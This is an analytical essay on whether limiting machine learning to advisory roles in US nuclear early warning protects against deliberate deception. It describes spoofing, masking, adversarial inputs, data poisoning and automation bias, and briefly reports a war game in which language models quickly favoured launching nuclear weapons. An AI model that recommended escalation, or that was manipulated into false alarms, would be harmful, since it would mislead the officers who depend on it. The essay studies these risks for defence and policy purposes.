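# Does keeping machine learning advisory contain adversarial failure in nuclear warning?

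## How nuclear warning works and how a learned component can be deceived

Nuclear warning means detecting a missile attack and reporting it to the people who decide on a response. It relies on sensors in space and on the ground, software, and military crews. In the United States, the reports ultimately go to the president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. The country also keeps an option called launch under attack, which means firing its land-based missiles after an enemy has launched but before the enemy's warheads land. That option requires quick and correct warning.

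Many officials and analysts accept machine learning in this system provided the software only advises human officers and triggers nothing by itself. This condition seems reasonable for ordinary software faults, since a person stands between the fault and the president. It is less clear that the safeguard works against a fault that an opponent causes deliberately. No public study has tested manipulated advice on serving warning crews, so the evidence comes from decision theory, experiments on people who received wrong advice from machines, past false alarms and procurement documents. How far this evidence applies depends on who does what in the warning chain and how many minutes they have.

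### One launch through the American chain

A ballistic missile burns its engines for only the first few minutes of flight, the boost phase, and coasts the rest of the way. While the engines burn, infrared satellites can detect the hot exhaust. The United States relies mainly on the Space-Based Infrared System. Its deployment began in 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), and the Space Force plans to replace it eventually.

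The satellites send their data to ground stations. Much of what outsiders know about the next step comes from a 2011 instruction of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the military command responsible for nuclear forces. STRATCOM released a redacted copy in 2018, and *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines it point by point. A control station at Buckley, Colorado, combines the satellite data into event reports and sends them to the warning centres. STRATCOM divides the work into detection, discrimination and notification. Detection means identifying a launch or nuclear explosion against aurora, solar glare, interference and known satellites. Discrimination means working out whether the event threatens American interests, and notification means passing the result to the command centres.

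The crews get plenty of practice. Hayes reports that a crew at Buckley handles between six and 20 missiles on an uneventful shift, compared with hundreds a day during recent wars. *Seconds Matter* (Ayre, 2026), a Space Force profile of a Buckley officer, describes timelines shrinking from minutes to seconds once the first alert appears.

People must then judge the event. NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command for aerospace warning, assesses attacks on North America, and STRATCOM takes over if NORAD cannot. Here, "officer" means any human in the warning chain who judges the data and reports an assessment upward. According to Blair (2019), *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, the early-warning teams at NORAD and STRATCOM must rate their initial confidence that a nuclear missile threatens North America as no, medium or high. At medium or high confidence, the staff notify the president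 and connect senior advisers by telephone or video. The commands also conferred during the Cold War. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* describes how NORAD's command director questioned the sensor sites while the Pentagon's command centre opened a "Missile Display Conference" with the other command posts.

Ground radars detect a missile later than infrared satellites do, because a distant missile has to climb into their view. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) places radar detection in the middle part of the flight and lists sites in California, Alaska, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom. A radar measures reflected radio waves and an infrared satellite measures heat, so a disturbance that fools one does not necessarily fool the other. Confirming an attack with two sensor types that use different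 physics is called dual phenomenology. The Congressional Research Service describes it as part of the system that assesses attacks for the president. It is harder to determine whether dual phenomenology protects as well against a deliberate attacker as against an accident.

Public accounts disagree about when a second sensor is needed. According to Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, the American system triggers an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. In Blair's sequence, the staff may have the president on the line before any ground radar has detected the missile. STRATCOM's definition of detection fits Blair's account better because it allows a sensor system or an operator to notify the command centres of anything that resembles a launch. The most likely reading is that a first report can be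 sent on satellite evidence alone, while the confirmed assessment waits for radar. If so, a false satellite report could reach the president several minutes before anyone can check it against radar.

### The minutes

Blair's timeline for a missile fired from Russia is the most detailed public one. It is an analyst's reconstruction and not an official schedule.

| Minutes after launch | Stage, according to Blair |
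|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite detects the exhaust, and the data go at once to the warning teams |
| 4 | The teams report their initial confidence |
| 4 to 9 | At medium or high confidence, staff notify the president and convene advisers |
| 9 to 10 | STRATCOM's commander briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the missiles, and the teams confirm the attack |
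| 10 to 17 | The president hears updates and deliberates |
| 17 to 22 | The president gives the order, and launch crews authenticate it and unlock their missiles |
| 22 to 27 | American land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27 to 30 | The first Russian warheads explode |

Other writers accept the total of about 30 minutes but divide it differently. An essay at War on the Rocks, a defence commentary site, allows five minutes for the launch sequence, which leaves 25 for everything before it. A Congressional Research Service note on the president's launch authority cites analysts who give the president less than ten minutes to absorb the information and decide. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, puts the president's time at two or three minutes at best. He stresses how much of the half hour it takes to confirm that the attack is real, which may explain some of the difference.

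The public record is much thinner for missiles fired from submarines near the American coast. The Congressional Research Service estimates that they might arrive in half the time, about 15 minutes, but neither it nor Blair splits that flight into stages. If the steps up to the president's briefing still took ten minutes and the launch sequence five, as in the figures above, no time would remain for a decision. This calculation is only illustrative, because crews would presumably hurry and a radar facing the sea might detect such a missile sooner. Blair adds that stealthy cruise missiles from submarines would probably escape detection altogether.

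The warning officer has even less time. Satellite detection comes at minute one and the confidence report at minute four. Software would have to produce its advice on that first report, and the officer would have to read and weigh it, all within about three minutes.

### What a learned component does

Nuclear warning systems have used software to sort sensor data for decades. Mishra and Reiner (2025) write in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that existing early-warning systems use rule-based software to identify launches and trajectories, and that human operators validate the results. The software always gives the same output for the same input, and security planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning they could follow and verify.

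A learned component is software that developers fit to data by machine learning instead of writing explicit rules for its behaviour. The simplest case is a classifier with two categories, "launch" and "no launch". The developers collect sensor records labelled with the right answers, run them through the software and adjust its internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. The classifier then scores each new record and gives an alert if the score exceeds a threshold. The component is advisory if its output goes to a human and triggers no action by itself.

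Such a classifier's false-alarm rate is the share of harmless events that set off an alert, and its miss rate is the share of real launches that do not. Lowering the alert threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms. Older warning systems face the same trade-off. In an instruction quoted by Hayes, STRATCOM describes the relationship between doing the job and issuing anomalous reports as adjustable, but concedes that "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated". Where to set the balance is a policy choice. For short-range missiles in regional wars, commanders accept more false reports in exchange for speed. For an attack on the United States, STRATCOM demands warning that is both timely and "unambiguous". Hayes considers this demand often misleading, if not delusional, given how degraded real information tends to be.

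### Why an opponent can make it fail

An adversarial input is one that an opponent chooses to make a learned component give a wrong output. Such inputs exist because developers fit the classifier to a limited set of examples, while the range of possible sensor records is practically endless. When a record is unlike the examples, the classifier has to extrapolate. Even when a record resembles them, the classifier's answer may depend on a feature that happened to accompany launches in the data but has little to do with whether an object is a missile. Nobody has ever recorded a large nuclear missile attack, so developers of nuclear warning systems have to take their examples of one from test launches, regional wars and simulation.

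Error rates measured in testing can understate how often a classifier will fail against an opponent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier misses 1 per cent of launches in testing. If misses were random and independent, the chance of missing all of ten missiles fired together would be 0.01¹⁰, or one in 10²⁰. But the 1 per cent may consist of launches that share some property on which the classifier fails. An opponent who finds that property and can reproduce it will give it to all ten missiles. The miss rate for that attack could then approach 100 per cent, while the rate on ordinary launches stays at 1 per cent. An opponent can also time a deliberate false alarm for the worst hour of a crisis, whereas an accidental one comes at a random moment, most likely a quiet one.

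Rule-based software can also fail under attack, since an opponent may learn a fixed rule and arrange events to satisfy or evade it. But engineers can read the rule and work out which inputs would defeat it. With a large learned component, they have to search for such inputs by testing, and finding none does not prove that none exist.

The attacker also faces obstacles. A missile must burn fuel to fly, which limits how far anyone can disguise it. An outside opponent has no copy of the classifier and does not see how it responds, so they have little chance to rehearse an attack. Most public demonstrations of adversarial inputs involve image classifiers that researchers could test repeatedly. These demonstrations show that learned components in general are vulnerable to such inputs, but not how easily an opponent could exploit that weakness in classified infrared or radar processing.

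### Spoofing and masking

An opponent can try to make the adviser report a threat that does not exist (spoofing) or miss a real one (masking). The opponent can attempt either by changing what the sensor detects or by altering data inside the network, and the officer's chance of noticing depends on the route.

When the opponent changes what the sensor detects, the equipment works as designed and accurately records a misleading scene. An officer may still interpret that scene correctly where the classifier did not, but opening the raw data will only show the same scene.

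An opponent can alter data inside the network after the sensor has recorded it correctly. If the change comes before the data split into the officer's display and the adviser's input, the two agree and both are wrong. If it affects only the adviser's input, the display is still correct, and an officer who compares them can see the conflict. This attack does not depend on machine learning, because an intruder with enough access could also rewrite an ordinary display, but a learned component adds one more place where altered data can do damage. The Congressional Research Service notes that the law already requires a yearly assessment of how well nuclear command systems would withstand a cyberattack.

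Crews would normally notice a blinded or destroyed sensor as an outage, and in the regional warning system that Hayes describes, they must report any change of capability that they expect to last more than two minutes. Masking an adviser causes no outage for them to report. The danger grows when the component serves as an upstream filter, software that removes or ranks sensor events before a human sees them. Simple rule-based filtering is already routine. According to Hayes, messages travel over a fast and a slow line in parallel, and software deletes the second copy. Deleting a duplicate loses no information, but when a learned filter discards events as "irrelevant", the officer may never get to review that judgement.

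### From the machine's error to the officer's

An adviser's error does harm only if it affects what the officer reports. This usually happens through automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking it against other evidence. Automation bias can lead someone to act on a wrong output (a commission error), which is the aim of spoofing, or to fail to act because the machine gave no alert (an omission error), which is the aim of masking.

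The machine's false alarm is distinct from the officer's commission error. Suppose a spoofed alert arrives at minute one of Blair's timeline. If the officer checks it and reports no confidence at minute four, only a false alarm has occurred. If the officer reports medium confidence because of the alert, that is a commission error, and the staff start calling the president. The case for keeping the machine advisory depends on officers checking and rejecting such alerts often enough.

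STRATCOM uses a similar pair of terms for regional warning. A "false report" includes a released report of an event that did not occur, and a "mission failure" is a valid event that the operator did not release. Neither definition, as Hayes reproduces it, depends on the cause. If masking caused the adviser to miss a valid event and the operator relied on it, the result would be a mission failure, just as it would be if the operator had looked away from the screen.

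### What is public and what is classified

The outline of the American warning chain is public, including the kinds of satellite, the main radar sites, the commands responsible, the principle of dual phenomenology and the approximate flight times. STRATCOM withheld parts of the 2011 instruction, including its ten measures of how well regional warning performs and some of the procedure for a catastrophic failure. Hayes cautions that newer procedures may have superseded the document. He also finds some of the secrecy pointless, because anyone can fill many of the gaps from open sources. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* similarly criticizes the reflex to classify anything to do with detecting nuclear explosions.

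The gaps that matter most for an attack on an adviser are harder to fill. Hayes knows of no current public figures for how many events the system detects and dismisses each day, and without them outsiders cannot estimate its false-alarm rate. Saltini and colleagues describe Russia's system as old and vast like the American one, China's as much simpler, and those of India and Pakistan as more centralised, so the American timings and roles apply only loosely to other countries. Even for the United States, Saltini and colleagues had to infer from open sources where artificial intelligence is or might be used in nuclear command, because so much of the system is secret.

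## The claim that advice is safe, and where learned software already sits

The case for limiting machine learning to advice starts from the fact that advisory software cannot act. A wrong output is therefore only a wrong suggestion, which a human can reject just as a senior analyst overrules a junior one's poor judgement. On this view, the human contains any software failure, whether a bug or an enemy caused it.

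### What the officer adds

The officer knows things that no sensor record contains. The usual example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet duty officer who received a warning of several American missile launches in 1983. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, recount that he suspected a malfunction, and correctly reported one, because the number of missiles was oddly low and the early-warning radars had not picked them up.

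An alert carries no authority of its own, so an officer who distrusts it can also report no confidence. The officer has to answer for that report, and software can't be held accountable in the same way. General Anthony Cotton, who then led STRATCOM, relied on this point when he told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that AI would remain subordinate to the "authority and accountability vested in humans". Shanahan, a former director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, quotes the testimony in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) as an example of what leaders of nuclear-armed states should declare in public.

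Defenders can add that officers also make mistakes without an adviser. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that analysts may struggle to process the growing volume of satellite and radar data during a crisis. Software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or detect when a warning comes from a faulty sensor. Technical failures like the latter have caused several nuclear false alarms. If an adviser prevents more errors than it introduces, banning it would make warning less reliable.

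The argument is that an attacker has to fool the advisory software and then, through its advice, the officer.

How much the second barrier adds depends on the evidence behind the officer's judgement. Petrov had his two clues because the fault was an accident. It showed an implausibly small attack and did not affect the radars. Someone planning a false alert would have good reason to make it plausible. The officer's wider knowledge may also come partly from other software. Shanahan warns that AI in intelligence and surveillance systems outside nuclear command can shape how decision-makers see a situation without their knowing it. An officer who doubts an alert because intelligence reports look calm, or believes it because they look alarming, may be checking one learned component against another.

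### Who holds the claim

Cotton gave the best-known version of this claim in 2024. He told a defence intelligence conference that advanced systems could inform commanders faster, but that "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* reports that he wanted AI because of growing threats, cybersecurity concerns and an overwhelming flow of sensor data. In the same speech he called for research into the "indirect integration of AI into nuclear decision-making processes" and into errors that cascade from one model to another. So he presented the human decision as the essential safeguard, but did not treat it as a complete one.

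China accepted a similar principle in a non-binding agreement in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. As Shanahan summarises the agreement, AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch.

The Pentagon restated its position in February 2026, during a dispute with the AI company Anthropic over military uses of its model Claude. A senior defence official told the Washington Post that policy still required "a human in the loop on all decisions on whether to employ nuclear weapons", and that no policy under consideration would hand this decision to AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran the story, under the title *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026).

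These officials promise that a human will decide, but in the passages quoted, none of them claims that a human will catch manipulated advice. That claim needs its own evidence, though supporters of advisory AI often infer it from the promise.

### The case against relying on a human in the loop

Depp and Scharre accept that AI could improve early warning, but they argue that merely having humans in the loop "will not be enough". One reason is automation bias. Another is that people are bad at watching a machine work correctly for hours and then noticing that it has failed. During the 2003 Iraq war, American Patriot air-defence crews shot down two friendly aircraft. Humans were in the loop both times, but they did not fully understand the highly automated system they were operating.

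Like nuclear warning crews, the Patriot crews had very little time to judge whether an object was hostile, and they depended on software to help them. But a Patriot battery can fire, whereas a warning crew only reports, and nobody had set out to deceive the Patriot software. The cases show that a trained crew can let a machine's error through. They don't show how often this happens, or whether a deliberate deception would be more or less likely to get past the crew than an accidental error. Experiments on people who receive wrong advice offer more direct evidence.

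In *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024), an Arms Control Association brief, Klare and Liang consider it premature to rely on algorithms for pattern analysis in strategic early warning, although officials often regard this as a moderate-risk use of AI. They object because developers would have to depend so heavily on simulations. An algorithm that has processed thousands of simulated surprise attacks may pick up warning signs that mean nothing in practice, and could then mistake a conventional strike for the start of a nuclear one. An opponent could also tamper with the training data (data poisoning), so that the software would already contain the error when it reached the warning centre.

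Klare and Liang propose that states put a "firebreak" between early-warning systems and the systems that authorise nuclear use, so that a human would have to carry the output of one to the other. This would stop a false alert from setting off launch preparations automatically. It would do much less if the human believed the alert and passed it on, which is also the weakness of the advisory rule that the firebreak supplements.

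Critics at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit, focus on the human decision. Paul Dean, who runs its global nuclear programme, told the Washington Post that the question is how far AI will affect that decision. He was responding to a war game at King's College London in which several language models quickly favoured launching warheads. The war game concerned advice on what to do, so it is weak evidence about software that classifies infrared tracks. Dean's colleague Isabelle Williams argues more generally, in NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, that it is unclear what meaningful human control amounts to once decision-makers rely on AI-generated assessments, or once AI has shortened the available time so much that they must rely on it to keep up.

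Williams wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out fail-safe reviews, which are comprehensive, independent and periodic checks that nuclear systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately, but she doubts that either assumption still holds. Reviewers could establish where learned components sit in a warning chain, which outsiders cannot do. To find the inputs on which a component fails, they would have to search for them as an opponent would.

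### What the official wording covers

All the official commitments reserve the decision to use nuclear weapons for humans. Most of the wording does not cover the filtering and scoring of warning data, which happen before anyone makes a decision. Depp and Scharre quote the American and British policies of 2022, and Shanahan describes the joint paper that France, Britain and the United States submitted to the United Nations that year.

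| Text | What it reserves for humans | Does it reach warning data? |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use | Possibly, through "informing" |
| French, British and US paper, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | Possibly, though it does not mention AI |
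| UK Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy, 2022 | Political control of nuclear weapons | Not expressly |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Authorising and carrying out launches | Not expressly |
| Pentagon statement, 2026 | Decisions on whether to employ nuclear weapons | Not expressly |

The word "informing" comes closest to a rule on warning data. An officer's confidence report plainly informs the president, and a filter that removes events before the officer sees them arguably does too. But the Posture Review covers only "critical" actions, and Depp and Scharre ask where these begin. They might be limited to the moments around the president's decision or include steps much further down the chain. Depp and Scharre also ask whether a person may simply deliver an algorithm's recommendation or must understand the data and form a judgement, and whether that person needs access to the raw data at all.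 On the loosest reading, an officer who passes on a confidence score would satisfy the policy.

The wording of a label can affect how much judgment is left to the analyst. Suppose a learned component detects signs that someone is fueling a missile. The display could read "fueling" or "preparing to launch", and either would count as advice and keep a human in the loop. An analyst who sees "fueling" may look for more information, but "preparing to launch" already contains the conclusion the analyst was there to reach.

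The "informing" language appears in some US policy statements but not others. The Biden administration repeated it in an October 2024 framework on AI in national security, according to the Arms Control Association. The State Department had earlier put similar words into a draft of its Political Declaration on military AI. The Arms Control Association still credits the declaration with a recommendation on humans in nuclear decision-making, but Shanahan reports that the final version does not mention nuclear weapons. His account is more specific because he compares the draft with the published text. The Pentagon's 2026 statement mentions only decisions on use. This omission does not prove that the commitment has narrowed, because the statement was a comment to a newspaper and described existing policy as unchanged.

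The nuclear pledge also leaves out missile defence, because firing an interceptor does not employ a nuclear weapon. Yet the software would be working on the same missile that a warning crew has to assess. The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic centred on a hypothetical case in which the military would use Claude to help shoot down an incoming intercontinental missile. The two sides disagree about what Anthropic's chief executive replied, but the company says it has agreed to missile-defence use. Congress once required an "affirmative human decision" for strategic missile defence, in a 1980s law that Depp and Scharre offer as a model. The bill that members of Congress introduced in 2023, like the pledge, concerns the use of nuclear weapons, and would deny funds to systems that launch them without meaningful human control.

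None of the passages quoted here limits how many real launches a filter may discard or guarantees that officers can see the discarded events. Classified instructions may do both. But the public commitment to human control leaves almost all decisions about how to treat warning data to the people who design and buy the software.

### FORGE

Experts disagree about how far this software has already entered nuclear systems. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to integrate AI directly into its nuclear command, control and communications systems. Scharre and Depp told War on the Rocks in 2026 that nuclear operations were "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI, although work continued on uses such as cybersecurity for nuclear command systems. But only weeks after Shanahan's article, a missile-warning contractor announced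 what looks like direct integration.

The Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE) is the Space Force's new ground system for infrared satellites. The first delivery, in April 2024, provided hardware. On 23 September 2025, the 11th Space Warning Squadron at Buckley accepted the second, which added the software that processes the satellite data. SciTec (2025), which developed this software, announced that it was delivering "AI/ML throughout the stack", meaning machine learning at every level of the processing. SciTec says the resulting system is much more sensitive, detects more and stealthier threats sooner, and tracks them for longer.

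The Space Force's own accounts do not mention AI or machine learning. Space Systems Command, which buys the system, praises better sensor processing, longer tracking and faster detection. Space Operations Command, which uses it, calls the new software more accurate and "more automated". This does not contradict SciTec, since a buyer may see no need to list the methods, but the only public source for the claim is the company's promotional statement. Ten days before the announcement, SciTec had disclosed that the space company Firefly Aerospace intended to acquire it, which gave it another reason to make its technology sound advanced.

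It is also uncertain whether FORGE is already part of nuclear warning. The unit that includes the 11th Squadron provides both strategic warning, of attacks on the homeland, and theatre warning, of missiles in regional wars. Space Systems Command says the Buckley centre that received FORGE handles theatre-level events, and it expects FORGE to support the "no-fail mission" of the 2nd Space Warning Squadron by early 2027. That phrase most likely refers to warning of an attack on the United States. If so, FORGE now operates in regional missile warning and will enter nuclear warning within months, unless the schedule slips.

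"Advisory" is a poor description of software like this, because an adviser gives an opinion on something the officer can also examine. SciTec lists image processing and signal detection alongside machine learning, and these stages determine whether a faint heat source is registered as an event. If learned components perform these stages, FORGE meets the formal definition of advice but filters what reaches the officer.

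Two features of FORGE affect how well it might withstand an attack. Both Space Force commands stress its cyber defences, which protect data inside the network but do nothing about an opponent who changes what the satellite observes. SciTec also plans to deliver improvements continuously, with four more major milestones within 24 months. Frequent updates let engineers fix weaknesses quickly, but crews may be using a later version of the software than the one tested for resistance to deception.

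### Northrop Grumman's false-track software

John Stengel, a director at the defence company Northrop Grumman, told the defence technology outlet C4ISRNET that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks, which are apparent missile paths with no missile behind them. The company's 2024 program for the existing infrared satellites, False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning, is meant to reduce them. Engineers trained it on real-world data. It compares each track with profiles of known missiles, using features such as speed, shape and altitude, and marks the tracks that do not fit.

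Reim, in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, reports some 1,200 false alarms for every real launch. An 80 per cent cut would leave 240 for each real launch, so people or software would still have a lot of sorting to do.

The figure of 1,200 also suggests that people see only a small part of what the satellites pick up. At 1,200 false tracks per missile, the six missiles that Hayes counts on a quiet Buckley shift would bring 7,200 false tracks in that shift alone, but C4ISRNET reports that Space Force personnel track thousands of potential missile incidents a month. The sources are evidently counting different things. One plausible explanation is that older software already discards most tracks before they reach a human. If so, a learned component would join a filter that has existed for years.

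As Stengel describes it, the Northrop program only advises. It flags a track that does not look like a real missile but still shows it to the operator, who decides. "This is all about assisting," he said. An operator who sees a masked missile labelled "probably false" can still object. The promised 80 per cent reduction fits this description only if it refers to tracks that need full attention. If doubtful tracks leave the screen, the program is an upstream filter. The 80 per cent also counts only false tracks removed, so a buyer would need to know the miss rate as well. Stengel said the aim was to let no real missile be sorted wrongly, but he was stating a goal, not a measured miss rate.

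The program's dependence on profiles makes masking possible, because a missile that fits no profile may look like a false track. Northrop planned to add new foreign weapons to the training data as they appeared. That works for weapons that intelligence agencies have observed, but less well for one an opponent has kept back for a first strike.

Northrop designed the program for satellites that serve nuclear warning, so its intended place is clearer than that of FORGE's learned components. It is less clear whether the program entered service. Northrop planned to deliver it in early 2025, and Reim reported that operational use would begin that year, but Agahi, writing in 2026, mentions it only as something Northrop was developing in 2024. Whether or not it entered service, the Space Force evidently wants software of this kind. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, summarises budget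 plans for infrared processing that include machine learning "to manage the cognitive workload of operators". Managing workload means deciding what operators can safely ignore, and an attacker who wants to mask a launch would target that decision.

### The Defense Innovation Unit's request

In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, invited companies to propose a more ambitious system. The *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* would combine satellite imagery, radar, live video and classified intelligence reports into one continuously updated picture of space and missile threats. It would have to display results within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two. It would also attribute events to particular actors and attach a confidence score to each alert.

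*Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) places the request for proposals in missile defence, where operators must quickly decide how to use scarce interceptors. Nothing is in service, but the request shows what the Pentagon wants. It does not mention nuclear warning, though that task is closely related to missile defence and the same radar and satellite data could feed both.

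Some of the requirements would help an officer check the output. Companies must provide transparent reasoning and a record of where the data came from, and document their models and training data so that the government can evaluate them. But the Defense Innovation Unit also wants the software to find patterns "far beyond the capabilities of human analysis alone". An officer who could not have found such a pattern will also have difficulty telling whether it is real, especially when the alert appears seconds after the data arrive. The security requirements cover access controls, certificates and known software flaws, but they do not include a test against data that an opponent has chosen in order to mislead.

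The alerts must support "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows". With an analyst in the loop, the software advises and a person has to act on the alert. With a human on the loop, a person supervises and can intervene, but the process continues if that person does nothing. An automated workflow has no such person, and the unit wants direct links between machines to drive automated command-and-control processes. A customer could start by using the product for advice and later automate the workflow without changing the model that produces the alerts. Keeping the product advisory would then depend on a setting that a commander short of time could change.

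## When advice can change a decision: a simple model

Advisory software can still determine what the officer reports. Whether it does depends on how strongly the officer already suspects an attack and how much weight they give the advice. Decision theory has a standard way to combine these two factors.

### The officer's odds

Odds compare the chance that an attack is under way with the chance that it is not, so odds of 1 to 1,000 mean a probability of about 0.1 per cent. The officer starts with prior odds, which reflect the political situation and intelligence. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable that evidence is if an attack is under way than if it is not. For an officer with an adviser:

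posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of the officer's own evidence × likelihood ratio of the advice

The formula is exact as long as the last ratio takes account of what the officer has already seen.

The officer reports an attack when the posterior odds pass a threshold, which depends on how bad missing an attack would be compared with reporting a false one. If a miss were ten times worse, the officer should report once the odds exceed 1 to 10. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) derives an equivalent rule from signal detection theory, a method for analysing decisions based on noisy measurements. *Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) had already applied that theory to people who supervise a process with the help of automatic alerts.

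American warning procedures have worked somewhat like this formula. In an *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) to their study of accidental nuclear war, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler compare strategic intelligence to prior odds. They quote a book by Blair, who wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence. Positive indications from any two were enough for high confidence. In a crisis, intelligence could supply one of the two, and a single false alarm from a sensor the other.

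### Pivotal advice

Advice is pivotal if it changes what the officer reports, given everything else the officer knows. Suppose the adviser can only raise an alarm, which multiplies the odds, or stay silent, which divides them. There are three possibilities:

- The officer's suspicion is so weak that even an alarm leaves the odds below the threshold. The officer reports no attack either way.
- The suspicion is so strong that the odds stay above the threshold even after silence. The officer reports an attack either way.
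- The odds lie in between, so the officer reports an attack after an alarm and no attack after silence.

Advice has no decision value if the officer would report the same thing with or without it. Stanford University's lecture material *Value-of-Information* gives the general rule that information is worth nothing if it will not change the decision. Likewise in medicine, a test is useful only if its result is likely to influence treatment, according to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes two resulting limits on the probability of disease. The doctor should rule out the disease without testing below the lower limit and treat without testing above the upper one.

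Between the limits, the officer's report always matches the adviser's output. An opponent who can choose that output can therefore choose the report, even though the officer has considered all the evidence and is free to disagree. The advice can improve the report only in these same cases, so a designer can't make it useful without giving whoever controls it power over some reports.

The range of odds in which advice can change the decision depends only on how informative the adviser is. A more accurate adviser therefore widens the range, while a commander who demands stronger proof of an attack shifts it without narrowing it. Meyer and Kuchar cite a related result from 1977 that the ideal gap between a person's threshold after an alarm and after silence does not depend on that person's skill or on how bad each mistake would be.

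Spoofing and masking cause harm in different parts of this range. In the lower part, the officer would not report an attack without the adviser, so a spoofed alarm creates a new false report, while masking only removes help the officer would have had. In the upper part, the officer would report the attack unaided, so masking suppresses a correct report by making the adviser falsely silent.

Research on attacks on AI rarely considers the person who receives the output. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, screened 9,275 papers on adversarial attacks published from 2021 to 2025 and found only nine that dealt seriously with the human side.

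### A worked example

In this illustrative example, an adviser detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm in 0.01 per cent of quiet periods (those with no missile attack, however tense). An alarm then has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 divided by 0.0001, or 9,900.

Now suppose that in any quiet period there is a 1 per cent chance that an opponent successfully spoofs the adviser. The chance of a false alarm rises from 0.01 per cent to about 1.01 per cent, and the likelihood ratio falls to about 98.

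Prior odds of 1 to 1,000 in a crisis mean 1,000 periods with an attack for every million without. Over these periods, the adviser raises 990 correct alarms. Without spoofing it also raises 100 false ones, so about 91 per cent of alarms are real. With spoofing it raises about 10,100 false ones, and only 9 per cent are real. The officer sees the same alarm in both cases. If there is spoofing, an officer who relies on the error rates from testing will believe an attack is very likely when it is unlikely.

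Silence can become weaker evidence in a similar way. The adviser is silent in 1 per cent of attacks and 99.99 per cent of quiet periods, so its silence is evidence of about 100 to 1 against an attack. If an opponent who launches an attack succeeds in masking it half the time, the adviser is silent in about half of all attacks, and the evidence falls to about 2 to 1. Suppose an officer's other evidence has raised the odds of attack to 10 to 1. If the adviser is silent and the officer trusts it, the odds drop to 1 to 10 and the officer reports no attack. Allowing for masking, the odds would be about 5 to 1, or about an 83 per cent chance of attack.

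The table also gives the range of odds in which the advice can change the officer's decision, assuming that the officer knows about the manipulation and reports an attack whenever one is more likely than not.

| Situation | An alarm multiplies the odds by | Silence divides the odds by | Advice is pivotal between |
|---|---|---|---|
| No manipulation | 9,900 | 100 | 1 to 9,900 and 100 to 1 |
| Spoofing succeeds in 1% of quiet periods | 98 | 99 | 1 to 98 and 99 to 1 |
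| Masking succeeds in half of attacks | 4,950 | 2 | 1 to 4,950 and 2 to 1 |

An officer who trusts the adviser's test results will follow its advice whenever the other evidence puts the probability of attack between about 0.01 per cent and 99 per cent. Spoofing makes the adviser's alarms useless as evidence but hardly affects the value of its silence, whereas masking makes its silence useless and only halves the strength of an alarm. Protecting the adviser against one therefore does little to protect it against the other.

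### Discounting the advice

A cautious officer could give alarms less weight because they may be spoofed. In the example, the lower limit of the pivotal range was 1 to 9,900, and this change raises it to 1 to 98. At crisis odds of 1 to 1,000, an alarm would no longer be enough, and the officer would also need independent evidence favoring an attack by about 10 to 1. This protects against spoofing, but the officer would also dismiss a correct alarm that nothing else supports. The possibility of spoofing therefore makes warning worse even if no opponent tries it.

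The right discount depends on how likely spoofing is:

| Chance of a successful spoof in a quiet period | Likelihood ratio of an alarm | Probability of attack after an alarm, at prior odds of 1 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9,900 | 91% |
| 0.01% | 4,950 | 83% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 47% |
| 1% | 98 | 9% |
| 10% | 9.9 | 1% |

Engineers can estimate the adviser's accidental error rates from tests and measure how often a given spoofing method works. They can't measure how often an opponent will try it, because that depends on what the opponent wants and whether it has found a weakness. The officer therefore has to judge the opponent's intentions to interpret what looks like a technical alert.

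A crisis makes this harder because it can raise the chance of spoofing along with the chance of attack. Suppose the prior odds of attack rise from 1:1,000 to 1:100, while the chance of a successful spoof rises from 1 to 10 per cent. The two changes almost cancel out, so the probability of an attack after an alarm is still about 9 per cent. An officer who adjusts only for the higher risk of attack would put it at about 50 per cent.

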